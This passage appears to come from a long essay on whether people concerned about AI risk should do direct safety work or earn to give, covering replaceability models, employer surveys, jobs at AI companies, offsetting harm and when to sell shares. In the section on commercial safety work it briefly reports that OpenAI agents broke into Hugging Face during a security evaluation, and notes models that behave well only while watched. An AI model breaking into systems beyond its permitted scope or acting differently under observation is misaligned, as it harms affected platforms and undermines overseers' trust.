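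The same calculation gives a very different result for someone with an offer from METR. A donation of $100,000 covers a quarter of a $400,000 salary, so the first factor falls from 2 to 0.25. If the person would also donate to METR, the factor of ten disappears. If half the work they would do there would have happened anyway, the donation does half as much good as the job. MacAskill's argument was strongest for causes where charity workers were low-paid and charities varied enormously in effectiveness, and well-paid safety research is very different from those causes.

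MacAskill also considers the practical objections that donors might burn out in jobs they dislike, fail to get a high-paying job, or absorb their colleagues' values and keep the money. He suggests that donors announce their plans publicly, make friends with other donors, and try the career for a year or two before deciding. He doesn't think everyone should earn to give, since somebody has to do the work that donors fund.

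### Doubts about replaceability

Tomasik later became less sure of his argument. In *Making money making change*, Tomasik (2014) followed up on an older article by writing that jobs might not be as replaceable as he had suggested. His essay now warns that some academics may be 3, 5 or even 20 times as productive as their colleagues, and advises people with an exceptional talent for useful work to do that work. He followed this advice, leaving Microsoft after four years to do research full-time.

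80,000 Hours, which MacAskill co-founded, also moved away from the argument. Its *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015) recommends asking an employer what it would do if it couldn't hire you. It adds that people who suit a job well are probably not very replaceable in it, and that anyone who claims a job has little impact because someone else would fill it needs a much more detailed analysis.

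The comparison is difficult partly because the person you displace goes somewhere else. Todd (2012), in *Which ethical careers make a difference*, pointed out that each replacement leads to another. If you take a job at METR, the runner-up may go to Apollo Research, whose own runner-up may go to a smaller group. Tomasik describes an extreme version in which all charities rank applicants the same way and have a fixed number of posts. Your arrival then pushes out only the weakest person they would have hired, so you add the difference between yourself and that person, which may be large.

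How much value a hire adds depends on whether the people they displace find other useful work. In the comments on 80,000 Hours' *Survey of EA org leaders about what skills and experience* (2018), a reader called AGB imagined a candidate who would produce $500,000 of value a year and a runner-up who would produce $400,000. If the runner-up can't find another useful job, hiring the first candidate adds only $100,000. If the runner-up does something nearly as valuable elsewhere, the hire adds close to $500,000. AGB had once assumed the second outcome, but had come to think the runner-up would more likely than not be out of work for a while, or stay in an ordinary job and donate a modest amount. AGB's description fits today's crowded junior job market in AI safety, but not the market for experienced researchers.

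METR's hiring difficulties suggest that some posts stay empty if the best candidate turns them down. Even then, hiring that candidate can mean losing the donations they would have made from another job. Tomasik gives the example of Nick Cooney, an animal advocate who might take a $25,000 salary from a charity but would donate $75,000 a year if he worked elsewhere. Hiring him would cost animal charities $100,000 a year in salary and lost donations.

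Donations can also do less good than they seem to, because they may pay for people who were already doing good work. Suppose your donation lets one organisation hire Bob away from another. Bob would have produced 1 unit of good in his old job and produces 1.3 in the new one. His old employer replaces him with Chris, who produces 0.6 and would otherwise have done nothing useful. Your donation has added 0.9 units, although it seems to have added the 1.3 that Bob produces.

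Whether money or people are scarcer matters at least as much as replaceability. Tomasik recommends earning if there are many good charities and too little money, and direct work if there is plenty of money but too few charities worth funding. If money and good charities are roughly in balance, people should do whichever they are better at, compared with others who share their aims.

### A simple model of the choice

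The following model doesn't come from any of these writers. It compares one year in a safety job with one year of earning to give, using six quantities:

- *v* is the value of your year of direct work.
- *v′* is the value of a year's work by the person who would replace you.
- *r* is the chance that the employer would fill the post without you.
- *C* is the full yearly cost of the post, including salary, benefits, office space and computing.
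- *D* is what you would donate in a year if you took the better-paid job.
- *m* is the value of a marginal dollar to the field. It is set at 1 for today, so *v* and *v′* are measured in dollars donated today.

If you take the safety job, the field gets *v* and the employer spends *C*. If you earn instead, the field gets your donation, worth *mD*. There is also a chance *r* that your replacement does the job, which is worth *rv′* on average. If the post stays empty, the employer keeps *C* and can spend it on something else, which is worth *m*(1 − *r*)*C* on average. Direct work is therefore better when:

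*v − rv′ > m(D + (1 − r)C)*

The left side is the value your work adds beyond what a replacement would add. The right side is the value of the money the field gives up by having you in the job.

In this example, a post costs $550,000 a year, which covers a $400,000 salary (near the middle of METR's range for researchers) and $150,000 of other costs. You could instead donate $150,000 a year, or 15% of the roughly $1 million that an ordinary researcher earns at a leading AI company. If you didn't take the post, the employer would have a 50% chance of finding someone else, who would be 80% as good as you.

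The left side is *v* − 0.5 × 0.8*v*, or 0.6*v*. The right side is $150,000 plus half of $550,000, or $425,000. Direct work is better if your year is worth more than about $708,000. If money becomes so plentiful that a marginal dollar does half as much good, the threshold falls to about $354,000.

The next table changes one feature of this base case at a time.

| Case | What changes | Direct work wins above (*m* = 1) | Direct work wins above (*m* = 0.5) |
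|---|---|---|---|
| Base case | Nothing | $708,000 | $354,000 |
| Post would stay empty | *r* = 0 | $700,000 | $350,000 |
| Highly replaceable person | *r* = 0.95 and *v′* = 0.98*v* | $2.57 million | $1.29 million |
| Very large donor | *D* = $3 million | $5.46 million | $2.73 million |
| Small donor | *D* = $20,000 | $492,000 | $246,000 |
| Lower-paying charity | *C* = $150,000 | $375,000 | $188,000 |

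A highly replaceable person should usually earn and donate. In this example, if 50 people could do a job almost equally well, the one who gets it adds about 7% of the work's value, and very few people do work valuable enough to make up for that. Someone whose shares would let them donate $3 million a year should also usually earn and donate, unless they could lead an important organisation or do research that hardly anyone else could.

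The threshold barely changes if you are the only person who can fill the post. You get credit for all of your work, but without you the employer could have spent the whole $550,000 on something else. The true cost of hiring you is therefore the donation you would have made plus the cost of the post, which is Tomasik's point about Cooney.

But the freed money helps only if someone uses it well. METR's founder says METR can raise the money it needs but lacks suitable people, so an empty post there might leave more money in the bank. If the unspent $550,000 did no good, the threshold in the base case would fall from $708,000 to $250,000.

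The funding opportunities a donor can find matter just as much. Coefficient Giving estimates that outside donors' gifts can do two to five times as much good as Good Ventures' marginal dollar, partly because of opportunities such as lobbying groups. Counting each donated dollar two to five times, while leaving the value of the employer's money unchanged, would raise the threshold to between $958,000 and $1.7 million.

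Employers' decisions give a rough idea of *v*. An employer that would spend $550,000 on its second choice presumably thinks that person's work is worth at least that much. If the first choice is better by the margin in the base case, the first choice's work is worth at least $687,500, just below the $708,000 threshold. For a good but unexceptional candidate, the two options can therefore be almost equal, and a slightly smaller donation or a slightly better worker would change which is better.

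This also limits how much plentiful money favours direct work. If a marginal dollar does half as much good, the employer can justify hiring a second choice whose work is worth only $275,000. The first choice's work might then be worth as little as $344,000, again just below the threshold. Plentiful money therefore strengthens the case for direct work mainly for people who are much better than the weakest candidate the employer would accept.

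### What the model leaves out

The model doesn't include what the displaced candidate does next. If that person finds other safety work that is worth half as much as the job they missed, after subtracting what it costs, the base-case threshold falls from $708,000 to $531,000. If they get discouraged and leave the field, the threshold stays at $708,000.

A one-year comparison is also a poor guide to a whole career. A junior researcher may produce little at first but be able to supervise others three years later. A few years at a company could teach useful skills or make it harder to leave. Donations may also grow, especially if they come from shares. For someone choosing a first job, comparing the likely course of each career is more useful, but the result is even more uncertain.

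*D* should include only money that no other funder would have provided. If the job that funds the donation increases the danger from AI, that harm has to be subtracted from the value of the donation.

Finally, *v* can be negative. Some people in the field think that past safety research made AI easier to sell and so sped up its development. A researcher whose work has that effect would do better to stay out of the field, even if they donated nothing.

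### What employers say a hire is worth

Nobody can observe *v* directly, so 80,000 Hours tried to estimate it by asking leaders of effective altruism organisations to put a dollar value on their staff. In its first attempt, reported in *What skills are effective altruist organisations missing* (2017), it asked what donation would make them indifferent between hiring and not hiring the last person they took on. The median of 12 answers was $307,000 and the average was $505,000.

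A second survey that August asked how much an organisation would need to be paid to make up for a typical recent hire having been unavailable to anyone for three more years. The median answer was $1 million for a senior hire and $250,000 for a junior one, according to 80,000 Hours' *What are the most important talent gaps in the effective altruism community* (2017). The average for senior staff was $7.6 million, but one extreme answer accounted for more than half of it.

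A similar question in June 2018 produced higher medians, $3 million for a senior hire and $450,000 for a junior one. Typical senior jobs were chief executive and director of research, while junior ones included research assistant and web developer. Answers for senior hires varied widely. Nine of the 27 people who valued a senior hire wanted at least $10 million, and 80,000 Hours' *What skills or experience are most needed within professional effective altruism* (2018) reports that the middle 80% of answers ran from $380,000 to $20 million.

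The 2018 medians, spread over three years, come to $1 million a year for a senior hire and $150,000 for a junior one. The junior figure happens to equal the base-case donation. But the respondents came from many kinds of charities, only a few were from groups such as MIRI, OpenAI and DeepMind, and all the figures long predate today's salaries and budgets.

Eighteen respondents answered a question directly about AI safety, which was how much Open Philanthropy should pay to add someone who could get a technical safety research job at OpenAI, DeepMind or MIRI. The median was $2.5 million for the person's whole career, or $250,000 a year if it lasted ten years. Respondents may have had very different ideas of what the money would otherwise buy. Some may have thought of grants Open Philanthropy would make that year, and others of its last and least valuable grants, decades later.

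### Why the answers didn't match behaviour

Critics noticed that the organisations weren't acting as if new staff were worth millions, since they were growing slowly and turning away applicants who looked qualified. Commenting on the 2018 results, someone hiring for Rethink Priorities said that the organisation had plenty of strong applicants, was limited more by money and management time, and felt no need to give up hundreds of thousands of dollars for a good hire.

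In *Many EA orgs say they place a lot of financial value* (2018), 80,000 Hours answered that leaders were valuing people who had already proved themselves. An organisation still has to find, train and learn to trust a new hire, who may not work out. This takes up senior staff's time, so an organisation can greatly value its existing staff and still hire only a few people a year. The surveyed groups together had hired about 30 to 50 people in the previous year.

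A commenter replied that an organisation has yet to pay most of these costs when it makes a job offer, so an applicant choosing between the job and earning to give should use a lower figure than the surveys produced. 80,000 Hours partly agreed, estimating that an organisation has paid about half the cost of hiring by that point. It added that hiring new staff with a donation involves the same costs.

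Management time can also make small differences between candidates matter much more. 80,000 Hours' *Why do some organisations say their recent hires are worth so much*, a May 2019 review of the debate, gives an example in which supervising any new hire uses $100,000 of a manager's time each year. After that cost, a candidate who produces $150,000 of value adds $50,000, one who produces $110,000 adds $10,000, and one who produces $100,000 adds nothing. The best candidate produces 36% more than the second but adds five times as much after the cost of supervision. The organisation therefore loses less by leaving the post empty when it can't hire a strong candidate, and strong candidates are harder to replace.

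The answers also depend on how much an organisation values extra money. Suppose a hire adds $300,000 of value after costs. An organisation that badly needs money would accept $300,000 to give up the hire. One that already has nearly all the money it can use, and gets only a tenth as much good from another dollar, would ask for $3 million. In the model's terms, the second organisation's answer is higher because its *m* is lower, while *v* is the same for both. A donor could instead give to an organisation that needs the money more.

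In its 2019 review, 80,000 Hours thought it likely that mistakes had made the estimates too high. Most respondents seemed to have thought for only a couple of minutes before answering, and they may have pictured losing a colleague more vividly than what extra money could do. Leaders also had reasons to think highly of the staff they had chosen. 80,000 Hours still believed recent hires were very valuable, but recommended against basing career decisions on the precise numbers.

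A newer survey asked more useful questions. Rethink Priorities' *Meta Coordination Forum 2024 talent need survey* covered 25 people at a meeting of effective altruism leaders. They were asked separately what they would need to be paid to accept their second choice, and what they would need to be paid to leave the post empty. On average:

| | Junior hire | Senior hire |
|---|---|---|
| First choice rather than second choice | $88,737 | $455,278 |
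| First choice rather than nobody | $272,222 | $1,450,000 |

These fit the model well. If there is an even chance that the employer would otherwise hire its second choice, taking the job is worth the average of the two rows, about $180,000 for a junior hire and $953,000 for a senior one. This assumes that respondents allowed for the salary they would save by leaving the post empty. The survey didn't specify how long the person would stay. Over three years, the job would be worth about $60,000 a year for a junior hire and $318,000 a year for a senior one, so someone who could donate $150,000 a year would do more good by earning to give than as a typical junior hire, but less than as a typical senior one. If the junior hire stayed only a year, direct work would do slightly more good than donating.

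The survey is still a weak basis for a decision about AI safety. Few of the organisations were comparable to METR, answers to each question typically varied by a factor of 100 to 1,000, and the highest answers strongly affect the averages. Some respondents found the questions too difficult. The gap between junior and senior staff is more believable than either dollar figure, because it also appears in the earlier surveys and fits the staff shortages that safety employers now report.

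### A calculator for a safety career

A first-year university student choosing between AI safety and starting a business tried to calculate *v* from the risk itself. In 2026 the student posted a calculator on the EA Forum that multiplies the reduction in risk from one person's work by the number of people at stake, then by what it costs to save a life through GiveWell's recommended charities. Its default settings include:

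- a 0.75% chance of an AI catastrophe
- a 5% cut in that risk whenever total research effort doubles
- a reduction of the person's contribution to 30%, to allow for replaceability
- 90 billion people at stake, most of them not yet born

The student concluded that a new researcher would do as much good as a donor giving about $5.1 million a year to GiveWell's charities. But the student had attributed the 0.75% figure to a forecasting group whose estimate was 25%, and couldn't say where the lower number had come from. After a member of the group pointed out the error, the student warned that other inputs were probably wrong too, and now endorses the post only as an illustration of what sceptical assumptions imply.

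Using 25% would make the answer about 33 times as large if nothing else changed. Counting only the roughly 8 billion people alive today would cut the original answer to about $450,000 a year. The 5% is a guess, because nobody has measured how much doubling research reduces the risk, and the result is directly proportional to it.

The calculator compares a safety job with gifts to global health charities, so even a correct answer wouldn't settle whether to work on AI safety or donate to it. If safety research is as valuable as the calculator implies, paying someone else to do it is also very valuable. One commenter thought that much less than $1 million a year given to AI safety would do more expected good than $5 million given to GiveWell. A high estimate of the danger raises the value of both safety work and safety donations, so it doesn't by itself favour either.

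### Giving before the new money arrives

The value of a marginal dollar may fall as AI companies' staff begin to donate. In *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors*, Kaufman (2025) argues for giving before then. Suppose other donors will give a charity $1 million this year and $10 million next year, and you have $200,000. If you give half this year, giving the other half this year too would raise the charity's budget by 9%, from $1.1 million to $1.2 million. Giving it next year instead would raise that year's budget by only 1%, from $10 million to $10.1 million.

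Kaufman said in the comments that he was mainly concerned about a sudden jump in funding, because projects usually do better with steadier funding. He wished he had given more to 80,000 Hours before Open Philanthropy began funding it.

Other commenters questioned whether the money would come. Michael Dickens gave Anthropic only a 30% chance of going public by the end of 2028 and a 50% chance of never doing so. Nick Laing expected many employees to find reasons to keep money they had meant to give away, since few people under 40 donate millions after a windfall. Anthropic went public in November 2026, but it is not yet clear whether its employees will give as much as they intended. The lock-ups are still in force, so donors have some time left to give before the largest sums could arrive.

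David Manheim pointed out that the new money won't reach every cause. It may well fund research into how AI models work internally, so early gifts could help that field prepare for it, but a donor who favours a pause in AI development has little reason to give early.

Vasco Grilo thought the largest funders should already have dealt with the problem. If Coefficient Giving expects money to do less good later, it can spend more now, until a dollar does about as much good in one year as in the next. Its large multi-year grants in 2026 are consistent with this. An individual's early gift probably adds little to a group with such a grant, and much more to a small or unpopular group without one.

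Organisations have long said that they prefer money early. In the August 2017 survey, the median respondent valued $100 now as much as $114 a year later. At that rate, a dollar received a little over five years from now is worth half as much as a dollar today. New or poorly funded groups had the strongest preference for early money, and one gave an answer equivalent to a discount rate of 44%. 80,000 Hours suggested that some donors could give earlier, but only if they would still be financially secure. It also warned that a charity with very large reserves may pay less attention to its donors.

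If the value of money is falling, it could also make sense to earn first and move to direct work later. For someone whose direct work is worth $500,000 a year, with the other figures as in the base case, earning is better while *m* is 1, because the threshold is $708,000. If *m* falls to 0.5 the following year, the threshold drops to $354,000 and direct work is better.

But work may also be worth more now. Half the respondents to the 2018 survey would have given up two equally good hires two years later to get their last good hire when they did. That implies the value of a hire falls by about 30% a year, much faster than the value of money, though 80,000 Hours cautioned strongly against basing career plans on this confusing question. New researchers also need time to become useful, so postponing the switch to direct work could mean losing more than a year of beginner's work. Someone with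 savings can avoid part of the problem by donating them and starting direct work now.

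## Earning to give from a job at an AI company

Many people who worry about advanced AI could earn the most by working at one of the companies building it. A researcher there might give away $150,000 a year, and Anthropic adds to its employees' donations of shares. But if the work makes a catastrophe more likely, that harm counts against the good the money does, by an amount that depends first on the job.

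### Safety, general and capabilities jobs

80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023, last major update August 2024) separates jobs aimed at reducing catastrophic risk from all others. These jobs include alignment research, some policy work, writing the rules for releasing models, and protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. 80,000 Hours thinks some of them are among the most useful jobs anywhere for people who suit them, even if the company as a whole is making the world more dangerous.

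Most other jobs help the company succeed. Product engineers, recruiters and sales staff speed up AI indirectly, by bringing in revenue, investment and people. Capabilities researchers speed it up directly, by training larger models or finding better ways to design and train them. 80,000 Hours advises against both kinds of job unless the applicant trusts the company's leaders enough to want the company to win.

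The line between safety and capabilities work is blurred, because alignment research can make models more useful and so easier to sell. In 2024, 80,000 Hours thought that fine-tuning finished models did less to speed up AI than building larger ones. That judgement holds up poorly now, because companies have since made large gains in reasoning and coding by training models further after the initial stage. An engineer who improves that later training may be doing capabilities work, even if the job is called something else. 80,000 Hours has also heard of companies encouraging applicants for safety jobs to apply for different roles.

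### Reasons to take the job

Apart from the pay, an AI company is one of the best places to learn how advanced models work and where they fail, which is useful for later work at an evaluator or in government. Staff can also influence the company by objecting to decisions, reporting wrongdoing or resigning. However, 80,000 Hours thinks the hope of changing a company's culture should be a bonus rather than a main reason to join. A careful company may also influence its rivals. After Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023, OpenAI and Google DeepMind produced similar policies.

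Someone less concerned might also take the job. MacAskill makes this argument about a petrochemical company, whose emissions add to climate change. If Sophie, the graduate in his earlier example, turns down an engineering job there, someone else will take it and the company will emit about as much. Accepting the job therefore makes nobody worse off, and her donations help people. She might also find ways to cut emissions that another engineer wouldn't look for.

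MacAskill also answers the objection that such a job would betray Sophie's principles. Friedrich Engels hated working for a capitalist firm but used the money to support Karl Marx's research, and MacAskill thinks this showed more integrity than refusing the job would have. He accepts that the case is harder if Sophie does more damage than her replacement would. The job is then justified only if the harm is a side effect of her work and her donations do much more good than the work does harm.

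### Reasons to refuse it

Replaceability is a weaker defence at an AI company than in MacAskill's example. 80,000 Hours points out that a job offer is evidence that you would do the work better than the next candidate, which is bad if the work is harmful. High salaries and fast hiring also suggest that the companies are short of talent, so one more good recruit means more work gets done.

The defence is weakest for the people who could donate most. A company that pays a researcher $30 million a year presumably believes that nobody else available would be nearly as valuable. If the company is right, the researcher would slow it down by turning down the job. An accountant at the same company is much easier to replace, but has far less to donate.

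Some people think that one person's effect on the pace of AI is too small to matter. An anonymous adviser quoted by 80,000 Hours said that about 6,000 authors attended a leading AI conference in 2021, so one more researcher would add only about 1/6,000 to the research. The adviser thought the safety benefit of the experience would outweigh the harm from the extra research. But a small share of a very large danger can still be serious, and a donation also makes only a small difference to the total. 80,000 Hours is wary of the argument because people could use it to excuse almost any harmful job.

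Faster progress may not always be worse. If computing power keeps growing while research slows down, later advances could come more suddenly and leave less time to adapt. An unusually careful company that takes the lead could also keep reckless ones from determining how fast the field moves. The second argument applies only to someone with good reason to think they work for such a company.

Respected safety researchers also improve a company's reputation, which can reassure legislators and help recruit idealistic engineers, including some who will work on capabilities. A commenter on *80,000 Hours is producing AI in Context*, an announcement of a new video channel, complained that career advice had made it acceptable for ethically motivated people to choose companies over poorly paid academic work. The commenter thought this weakened universities as independent critics and as advisers to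 governments.

Money and colleagues can gradually change an employee's judgement. Shares that vest over several years reward people for staying, and some stay longer than they think they should. Until a public outcry in 2024, OpenAI used financial pressure to get departing staff to promise not to criticise it. 80,000 Hours recommends keeping enough savings to quit and spending time with people whose income doesn't depend on the company.

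A stricter safeguard is to promise, before applying, to give away everything the job pays above the next-best offer. Someone choosing between $1 million at an AI company and $400,000 at METR would give away the $600,000 difference, before tax. They would then gain nothing personally from choosing the company. But the promise doesn't remove the bias completely, because they might still want the company's shares to rise so they could give more.

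### Whether donations can offset the harm

MacAskill later became more cautious. 80,000 Hours' *Is it ever OK to take a harmful job*, which he wrote with Benjamin Todd, advises against nearly all careers that directly cause serious harm, even if the benefits seem to outweigh the harm. This is partly because there is usually a less harmful job that is almost as good. People also tend to overestimate the good they will do, especially when they profit too, and they overlook damage to their character and their movement's reputation.

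According to the article, taking a harmful job may sometimes be acceptable. Based on a rough reading of the philosophical literature, it suggests that many people would accept serious harm if the benefits were about 100 times larger. People who judge actions mainly by their results might accept a ratio of 10, while others would want more than 1,000. If the harm is only a side effect, benefits two to five times as large may be enough. Another consideration in the article is whether the people harmed have consented.

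The main example from 80,000 Hours is a financier who earns $200,000 and gives $50,000 a year to the Against Malaria Foundation. 80,000 Hours assumes that a dollar given there does 80 times as much good as a dollar given to a random American, so each year's donation does as much good as giving $4 million to Americans. It cites estimates that a typical finance job costs the economy about $42,000 to $70,000 a year. By these figures, the benefits are more than 50 times the harm.

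This result doesn't carry over to AI, because it depends on the factor of 80. The financier harms fairly rich people a little and helps very poor people a lot. When an AI researcher donates to safety, the donations reduce the same danger that the researcher's work adds to, so no such multiplier applies.

Another way to measure the harm is by the safety donations needed to cancel it. A researcher who gives $150,000 a year would meet the 100-to-1 standard only if the job did less than $1,500 of harm a year, and the 10-to-1 standard only if it did less than $15,000. The side-effect standard would allow $30,000 to $75,000. Suppose all capabilities work does $100 million of harm a year and 5,000 people are equally responsible. Each then does $20,000 of harm, and the donation meets only the side-effect standard. If the total is $1 billion, each does $200,000 of harm, which is more than the donation.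 Nobody has a good estimate of the total. The people who would suffer in a catastrophe also haven't agreed to the risk, which counts against the job even if the ratio looks acceptable.

Philosophers have studied offsetting mostly in connection with climate change. Berkey (2024), in *When Is It Permissible to Impose and Offset Risks?*, discusses Christian Barry and Garrett Cullity's distinction between two ways to offset a flight. A passenger can "sequester", which means removing as much carbon from the air as their share of the flight put in, for example by planting trees, or "forestall", which means preventing someone else's emissions. Barry and Cullity think sequestering often makes the original act permissible but forestalling typically doesn't. Berkey doubts that the difference matters so much.

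A safety donation looks more like forestalling, since it can't remove a researcher's ideas from a model. But AI donors avoid one problem with carbon offsets. In *Do we impose undue risk when we emit and offset?*, Barry and Cullity answer Orri Stefansson's objection that the people harmed by emissions may not be the people who benefit from the offset. They reply that what matters is whether an act worsens anyone's prospects. If a catastrophe would kill everyone, a donation that reduced the risk by more than the job increased it would improve everyone's prospects. However, the donation would have to work in time, and the donor can be far surer that they did the work than that the donation reduced the risk.

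*Can we offset immorality?* (Askell 2016) raises a different difficulty. If offsetting is acceptable because it leaves the world better overall, the donation needn't help the same kind of victim, and someone who harms animals could offset the harm by helping people. By the same reasoning, an AI researcher could give to malaria charities instead of safety groups. A researcher who thinks they owe something to the people they put at risk can't accept that conclusion. The reasoning also has no obvious limit, since a large enough donation would seem to excuse fraud.

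Together, these arguments make offsetting a poor reason to take a capabilities job. They are much weaker when applied to an accountant or a product engineer, who has little effect on the pace of AI and could give to work that would otherwise go unfunded.

### Safety work the company would have paid for anyway

A safety job may also do less good than it appears to, because AI companies would pay for some safety work anyway to protect their business. A company that cared only about profit would fund safety until another dollar spent on it earned no more than a dollar spent on capabilities. Anyone who did that safety work for less would mostly save the company money, which it could spend on more powerful models.

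Suppose a company needs 50 people to stop its products from taking harmful actions. If a worried researcher takes one of the posts, the team still has 50 people. If the researcher is 20% more productive than the person the company would otherwise have hired, the team gains only a fifth of that person's output. An outside charity faces the same problem if it uses donations to build a tool that companies were about to build themselves.

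The argument doesn't apply to safety work without commercial use. Customers may never notice whether a model shares its developers' aims or only behaves well while being watched, and methods that matter only for far more capable systems bring in no money today. No company makes money from finding ways to check that countries obey an AI treaty. A company also needs people who care about the underlying danger, because others may settle for a fix that makes a problem harder to see. Some companies probably spend more on safety than profit alone would justify, and a good researcher may persuade them to spend even more.

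Which safety work counts as commercial can change quickly. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security evaluation. Companies then had a much stronger business reason to prevent such break-ins, so donors had less reason to pay for that work. There is no public data on how company safety budgets respond to outside research or individual hires, so the size of the effect is unknown.

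Some people go further and argue that preventing small accidents can be harmful, because visible accidents persuade governments to act. Relying on this is risky because it assumes that the accidents will stay small and that governments will respond well, and the accidents harm their victims either way.

The displacement argument narrows the gap between safety work and earning to give. Someone whose safety job would be routine product testing might do more good by taking a harmless, well-paid job and donating the money to policy work or research that no company would pay for.

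### Selling shares now or later

An employee with shares to give must decide when to sell them and when to donate. These decisions can be separate, because a donor-advised fund can sell the shares, invest the money more widely and make grants later. However, the 2025 essay *Reasons to sell frontier lab equity to donate now* warns against using such a fund for anyone who may want to fund lobbying groups, since its money can go only to charities.

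An employee who keeps the shares relies heavily on one company, which may also pay their salary. *Most donors get risk wrong* (Lewars, 2026) cites Hendrik Bessembinder's study of about 26,000 American stocks since 1926. Most returned less over their lifetimes than short-term government debt, and 4% of companies produced the market's entire net gain. Other safety donors own the same few AI stocks, so a crash would cut most of the field's funding at once. Lewars points out that a donor who had diversified could then do an unusual amount of good.

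When Anthropic's staff could sell shares in April 2026, so many kept theirs that investors couldn't buy as many as they wanted. The company's value has risen steeply since then, so holding has paid well so far, but one good outcome is little evidence that it was a wise decision.

A later dollar may also buy less. The 2025 essay predicts a large increase in donations and argues that rising AI shares also make opponents of regulation richer. People in the industry had announced plans to spend over $100 million against AI rules, while safety advocates were spending about $10 million a year to influence US policy. Early gifts also give policy groups time to get to know politicians.

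Donors may know more if they wait. One commenter on the essay illustrated this with invented numbers. Suppose $1 given to the commenter's favourite project today does as much good as $1.70 given to it in a year. If the money had to go to that project, waiting would make sense only if the shares rose by more than 70%. But the commenter might find a better project during the year, so $1.40 that could go anywhere would be worth as much as $1.70 tied to the old one. Waiting would then make sense if the shares rose by more than 40%. Others replied that donors learn faster by funding work and seeing what happens.

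*Contra MacAskill on saving money* argues against saving money for an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI rapidly improves itself, because people may have little control by then. A commenter on the post thought waiting made more sense for donors who care less about preventing extinction than about steering humanity towards the best possible future, because the way to do that may become clearer later.

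### Mission hedging

Mission hedging means holding an asset that pays most when a donor's money is most needed. A foundation that fights climate change might buy oil shares, since it would have more to spend if the world burned more oil. An AI safety donor might keep AI shares for the same reason. *A generalized strategy of mission hedging* extends the idea to careers, including joining an AI company, because a position there could matter most if AI becomes very powerful.

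The hedge works only if the shares rise along with the need for money. *Philanthropists Probably Shouldn't Mission-Hedge AI Progress* estimated in 2022 that a simple portfolio of AI-related shares would have a correlation of at most 0.3 with AI progress, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Semiconductor shares followed scores on AI tests barely better than the whole American stock market did. Under most assumptions, a diversified portfolio bought partly with borrowed money did better than hedging. But at the time, no company that mainly built advanced AI was listed on a stock market. Anthropic's shares may follow AI progress more closely, though they could also fall if a rival moved ahead.

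The shares could even be the opposite of a hedge. *Does EA's funding base have the wrong correlation structure?* suggests that AI shares may collapse just when AI goes badly and donations are most urgent. The post also raises the objection that a collapse would more likely mean AI had turned out less powerful than expected.

For example, an employee might have $1 million of shares to give and could donate now or in three years. Fast AI progress would raise the shares' value to $3 million, and disappointing progress would cut it to $500,000, with each equally likely. The same money in a diversified fund would grow to $1.2 million either way. The table gives the average good done by each choice, measured in dollars donated today.

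| Choice | Later dollar worth $1.00 if progress is fast, $0.20 if slow | Later dollar worth $0.20 if progress is fast, $1.00 if slow |
|---|---|---|
| Give now | $1 million | $1 million |
| Sell, diversify and give in three years | $720,000 | $720,000 |
| Keep the shares and give in three years | $1.55 million | $550,000 |

In the first column, fast progress makes the danger urgent and good projects still lack money, so the shares are an excellent hedge. In the second column, fast progress has also made every other donor with AI shares rich, and the best projects already have funding. Keeping the shares is then the worst choice, even though it produces the most money on average.

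With the other figures in the first column unchanged, keeping the shares does more good than giving now only if a later dollar is worth more than about 63 cents when progress is fast. If a catastrophe came before the donor could spend anything, that dollar would be worth nothing, and keeping the shares would do only $50,000 of good.

Someone who supports technical research popular with Anthropic's staff is probably closer to the second column and should give early. Someone who supports campaigns to pause AI is closer to the first column, because few of the newly rich donors are likely to fund those campaigns. But that person would keep shares that lose value if the campaigns succeed.

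## How earning to give has affected the supply of safety workers

Ordinary earning to give has probably had little effect on how many people work on AI safety. Individual donors gave about $2 million of the roughly $145 million the field received in 2023. Sam Bankman-Fried, who also said he was earning to give, had a much larger effect. His FTX Future Fund made about $32 million in AI safety grants in half a year and then collapsed, disrupting the plans of people who had relied on it. Career advice may also have steered some people away from research, but nobody has counted them.

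### How it could add or remove workers

Earning to give reduces the number of safety workers if it leads able people to work at banks or software companies instead of doing safety research. The donations can increase the number by paying for jobs and training. People who fail to get a safety job may also stay involved in the field as donors and apply again later, and a well-paid job can provide skills and savings for a move into safety work.

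| Possible effect | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|
| Able people earn instead of doing research | Donors who turned down safety jobs, or were qualified and never applied |
| Donations pay for posts and training | Posts that would have gone unfunded without those donors |
| People who can't get a safety job stay attached | Rejected applicants who donate returning more often than those who don't |
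| Skills and savings help with a later move | Former earners doing better in safety jobs than similar people who joined directly |

Most of this evidence doesn't exist, and some of it would be hard to interpret. For example, rejected applicants who donate might return more often because they already cared more.

The best evidence is on funding, and it suggests a small effect. At $150,000 for a year's work, $2 million pays for about 13 people. Individuals also gave through the Long-Term Future Fund, but even if all of its $4.3 million in grants came from them, their share of the field's money in 2023 would have been only about 4%. Small gifts may have helped some newcomers who had no other source of funding. These figures exclude Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, who made their fortunes in technology before they took up AI safety.

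### The advice from 2011 to 2015

80,000 Hours promoted earning to give heavily after its founding in 2011. William MacAskill wrote an article headlined with the advice that people who wanted to save the world should "go work on Wall Street". *Earning to give vs altruistic career choice revisited*, an early reply to the article, quotes his example that training a guide dog for a blind person costs about $40,000, while curing someone of trachoma, an infection that destroys sight, costs less than $25. This is a good argument for choosing a charity carefully, but it has little bearing on a field that has few researchers and needs to train more.

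By July 2015, 80,000 Hours had changed its mind about how many people should earn to give. It said it had once believed that a large proportion should, and had led with the idea as a marketing strategy. When it asked four of its staff what share of altruistic graduates from good universities, if open to any career, should aim to earn to give in the long term, they answered 10%, 15%, 15% and 20% (80,000 Hours, 2015). MacAskill regretted how he had presented the idea. He hadn't expected it to stick so firmly in people's minds, or realised that he would have to steer journalists away from it.

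80,000 Hours gave several reasons for the change. Effective altruism organisations generally said they lacked people more than money, and some donors could each already pay several salaries. Good Ventures planned to spend most of its billions over the next 30 to 40 years. Elon Musk and Open Philanthropy had begun to put millions into AI research that almost nobody had funded two years earlier. Many people would only ever want an ordinary, well-paid career, so those willing to do anything could help more by taking the jobs that others didn't want.

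The article acknowledged that the shortage of people might be temporary, because a small field such as AI safety could start new projects that needed much more money. It also said that far too few people outside effective altruism considered earning to give.

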